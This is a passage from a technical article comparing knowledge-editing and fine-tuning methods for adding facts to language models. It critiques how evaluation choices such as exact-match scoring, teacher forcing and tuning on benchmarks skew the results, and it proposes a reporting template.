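With the first method in the table, the model retained 51% of the first 200 facts and 96% of the last 200 when it was trained on one fact after another. With repeated passes, it retained at least 97% of every group. Changing the order did not reliably protect general abilities, and in some other comparisons they got worse. Larger batches helped more, probably because averaging over many facts gives a steadier gradient.

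Another common version of the baseline scored close to zero in either order because it trained the model on only the last token of each answer. A model trained this way on "Nicholas Carminowe" would practice finishing the name but not starting it.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the best part of each model to train. For Llama, this was a single feed-forward matrix in layer 22 of 32. They compared the result with other methods on 3,000 facts:

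| Method | Trained questions right | Reworded questions right | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.3% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| RLEdit, a successor to MEND | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4% |
| Fine-tuning one matrix | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| Full update | 98.5% | 87.6% | 40.4% |

They conclude that full updates are too destructive for practical use, but the damage varied greatly between models. On the same facts, a full update lowered Mistral-7B's general-ability score from 44.8% to 16.1%, while Qwen2.5-7B's hardly changed (58.5% before, 59.1% after). Qwen lost 5 points on a second dataset and less than half a point on a third. Full updates also did best on reworded questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

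The comparison somewhat favours the researchers' own method. They chose which part to train using three of the five benchmarks that make up the final score for general abilities. Repeated passes also require access to every earlier fact, which makes the task easier than when a method can use each fact only once. When facts arrive one by one, Yang and colleagues suggest adding each to the collection and training again. For 1,000 facts, one pass over the collection after each arrival would mean 500,500 training examples instead of 1,000. Training after every 100 facts would reduce this to 5,500.

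The number of facts affects the ranking too. When Meng and colleagues added 10,000 facts to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the model answered 69.6% of the questions correctly after plain fine-tuning, compared with 19.4% after MEND and 96.7% after MEMIT. But in Liu and colleagues' test with one fact at a time, MEND did far better than MEMIT on verbatim questions. MEND is particularly unsuited to a long series of edits because its second network is trained on the original weights. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that MEND gradually stops working as the weights move away from their original values.

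Many comparisons also give the baseline less varied training text than the other methods. Some of the "reworded" questions in Yang and colleagues' tests were the original question with irrelevant text in front. MEMIT trains with random text before each prompt, so it had already seen this kind of input. When the researchers gave their fine-tuning method five such prefixes per fact, Qwen's score rose from 11.8% to 44.9%, above MEMIT's 40.9%. An earlier study, *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), also found that small changes, such as computing the loss only on the answer, let fine-tuning match or beat specialised methods when adding many facts.

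For continued pretraining on documents, the corresponding weakness is training only on the original wording. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tested this with Wikipedia text about events in the United States from August to November 2023. They searched for a suitable learning rate and asked 910 multiple-choice questions with four options each:

| Model | Before training | Original text | With ten paraphrases | Retrieval, no training |
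|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Paraphrases increased Mistral's gain from 2.3 points to 10.7 and turned a large loss into a small gain for Llama. Retrieval was still much better, and it scored higher with the original model than with a trained one. The test suited retrieval because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage that the search could find. In separate tests on school and university subjects, Ovadia and colleagues tried retrieving one to five passages and reported whichever number scored best on the test questions. For Mistral on anatomy, the score ranged from 61.5% to 68.1% depending on that number. This difference is too small to explain a gap of 29 points on recent events, but retrieval settings, like learning rates, need to be chosen on separate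 validation questions.

### How scoring changes the result

Besides using a judging model, Liu and colleagues scored answers by exact match. They joined the question to the model's output and counted the answer as right if any accepted answer appeared anywhere in the combined text. On the 165 verbatim specificity questions, the two methods disagree completely:

| Method | Exact match | Judging model |
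|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 13.2% |
| Text in the prompt | 94.5% | 18.8% |
| Full update | 99.4% | 15.8% |
| Middle-upper-layer update | 93.3% | 20.7% |
| PropMEND | 95.2% | 24.1% |

The untrained model scored 90.9% because many questions contained an accepted answer. For a question such as "Which country does the president of France lead?", the search would find "France" in the question, regardless of what the model wrote.

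Searching only the output would fix this, but it would still reward a model for reciting the document. Suppose a model responds to every question about Adam Jacobson by reciting his biography. The output names the U.S., South Korea and China, so the search would count it as right on where he was born, where he spent his adult life and where he retired, even though the model hasn't shown that it knows which country answers which question. Longer documents contain more names and dates, so accidental matches are more likely. The scorer should take only the model's first short answer, and mark that answer wrong if it lists several incompatible possibilities.

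The choice of scoring also affects how the methods compare. On non-verbatim efficacy, PropMEND and the prompt both scored 22.4% with the judging model, but with exact match PropMEND scored 17.3% and the prompt 12.4%. PropMEND's gain over the untrained model hardly changed (13.2 points with the judge, 13.3 with exact match), so that finding is more secure. The ratio of PropMEND's score to the untrained model's is less informative, because it was 2.4 with the judge and 4.3 with exact match.

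Exact match can also be too strict. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that it may reject a synonym or a different format. A judging model can accept these, but the results then depend on which scores count as correct. Liu and colleagues' judge scored answers from 0 to 10, with 7 for an answer that had minor omissions, so a study that counts 7 as correct will report better results than one that requires 10.

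A more serious problem is teacher forcing, in which the test program feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts each next token. A model that gets the first token wrong still receives the right one before predicting the second. A model with an 80% chance of getting each of three tokens right scores 80% on average, but it would write the whole answer correctly only about 51% of the time. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that teacher forcing raised the scores of every editing method it tested, with the largest increases for weaker methods.

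An unchanged model can appear to have poor specificity under some accuracy measures. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35.7% on about half of a standard dataset and 0% on the rest before any editing. Under another measure, it scored 97.6% and 81.2% on the same two parts. Scores from before and after training therefore have to use the same measure.

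### A reporting template

The table below applies a reporting template to Liu and colleagues' full update of the small Llama model on RippleEdit:

| What to report | Result for the full update |
|---|---|
| Learning rates tried, and how the final one was chosen | 0.00001, with no search reported |
| Preparation, including practice data and training time | Brief training on trivia questions; time not reported |
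| Reference scores on non-verbatim efficacy | 9.2% untrained, 22.4% with the text in the prompt |
| Verbatim efficacy | 11.6% before, 76.0% after |
| Non-verbatim efficacy | 9.2% before, 7.8% after |
| Non-verbatim specificity | 27.7% before, 16.0% after |
| General abilities | Not measured |
| Questions that went from right to wrong | Not reported |
| Repeated runs | Not reported |
| Specificity at equal efficacy | Not reported |

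Every method should get the same number of tuning runs, on texts kept separate from the test. Researchers also need to decide beforehand how to choose the best run. They might pick the one with the highest non-verbatim efficacy among runs that lose no more than two points of specificity. Tuning for verbatim efficacy alone would favour the settings most likely to make a model repeat the new text.

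The averages don't show how many answers went from right to wrong. Of the 2,099 non-verbatim specificity questions, the model answered about 580 correctly before the update and 335 after it. It must have lost at least about 245 correct answers, but it could have lost all 580 if its 335 correct answers after the update were all to questions it had previously gotten wrong.

Liu and colleagues used a paired bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the test questions to see whether a difference between methods persists. This accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for chance in training. The baseline takes only four steps on a single text, so its training can vary little. PropMEND's second network is trained on thousands of practice examples, and another training run could produce a noticeably different network. Repeated runs are therefore especially important for PropMEND.

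Here is an invented example of a comparison at equal efficacy, with efficacy followed by specificity at two settings for each method:

| Method | Gentle setting | Strong setting | Specificity at 60% efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 50% / 25% | 80% / 16% | 22% |
| Rival method | 40% / 26% | 70% / 20% | 22% |

The values in the last column are linear interpolations between each method's two results. Reporting only the strong settings would make the rival method look four points better on specificity, even though the two methods do equally well when they have learned the same amount.
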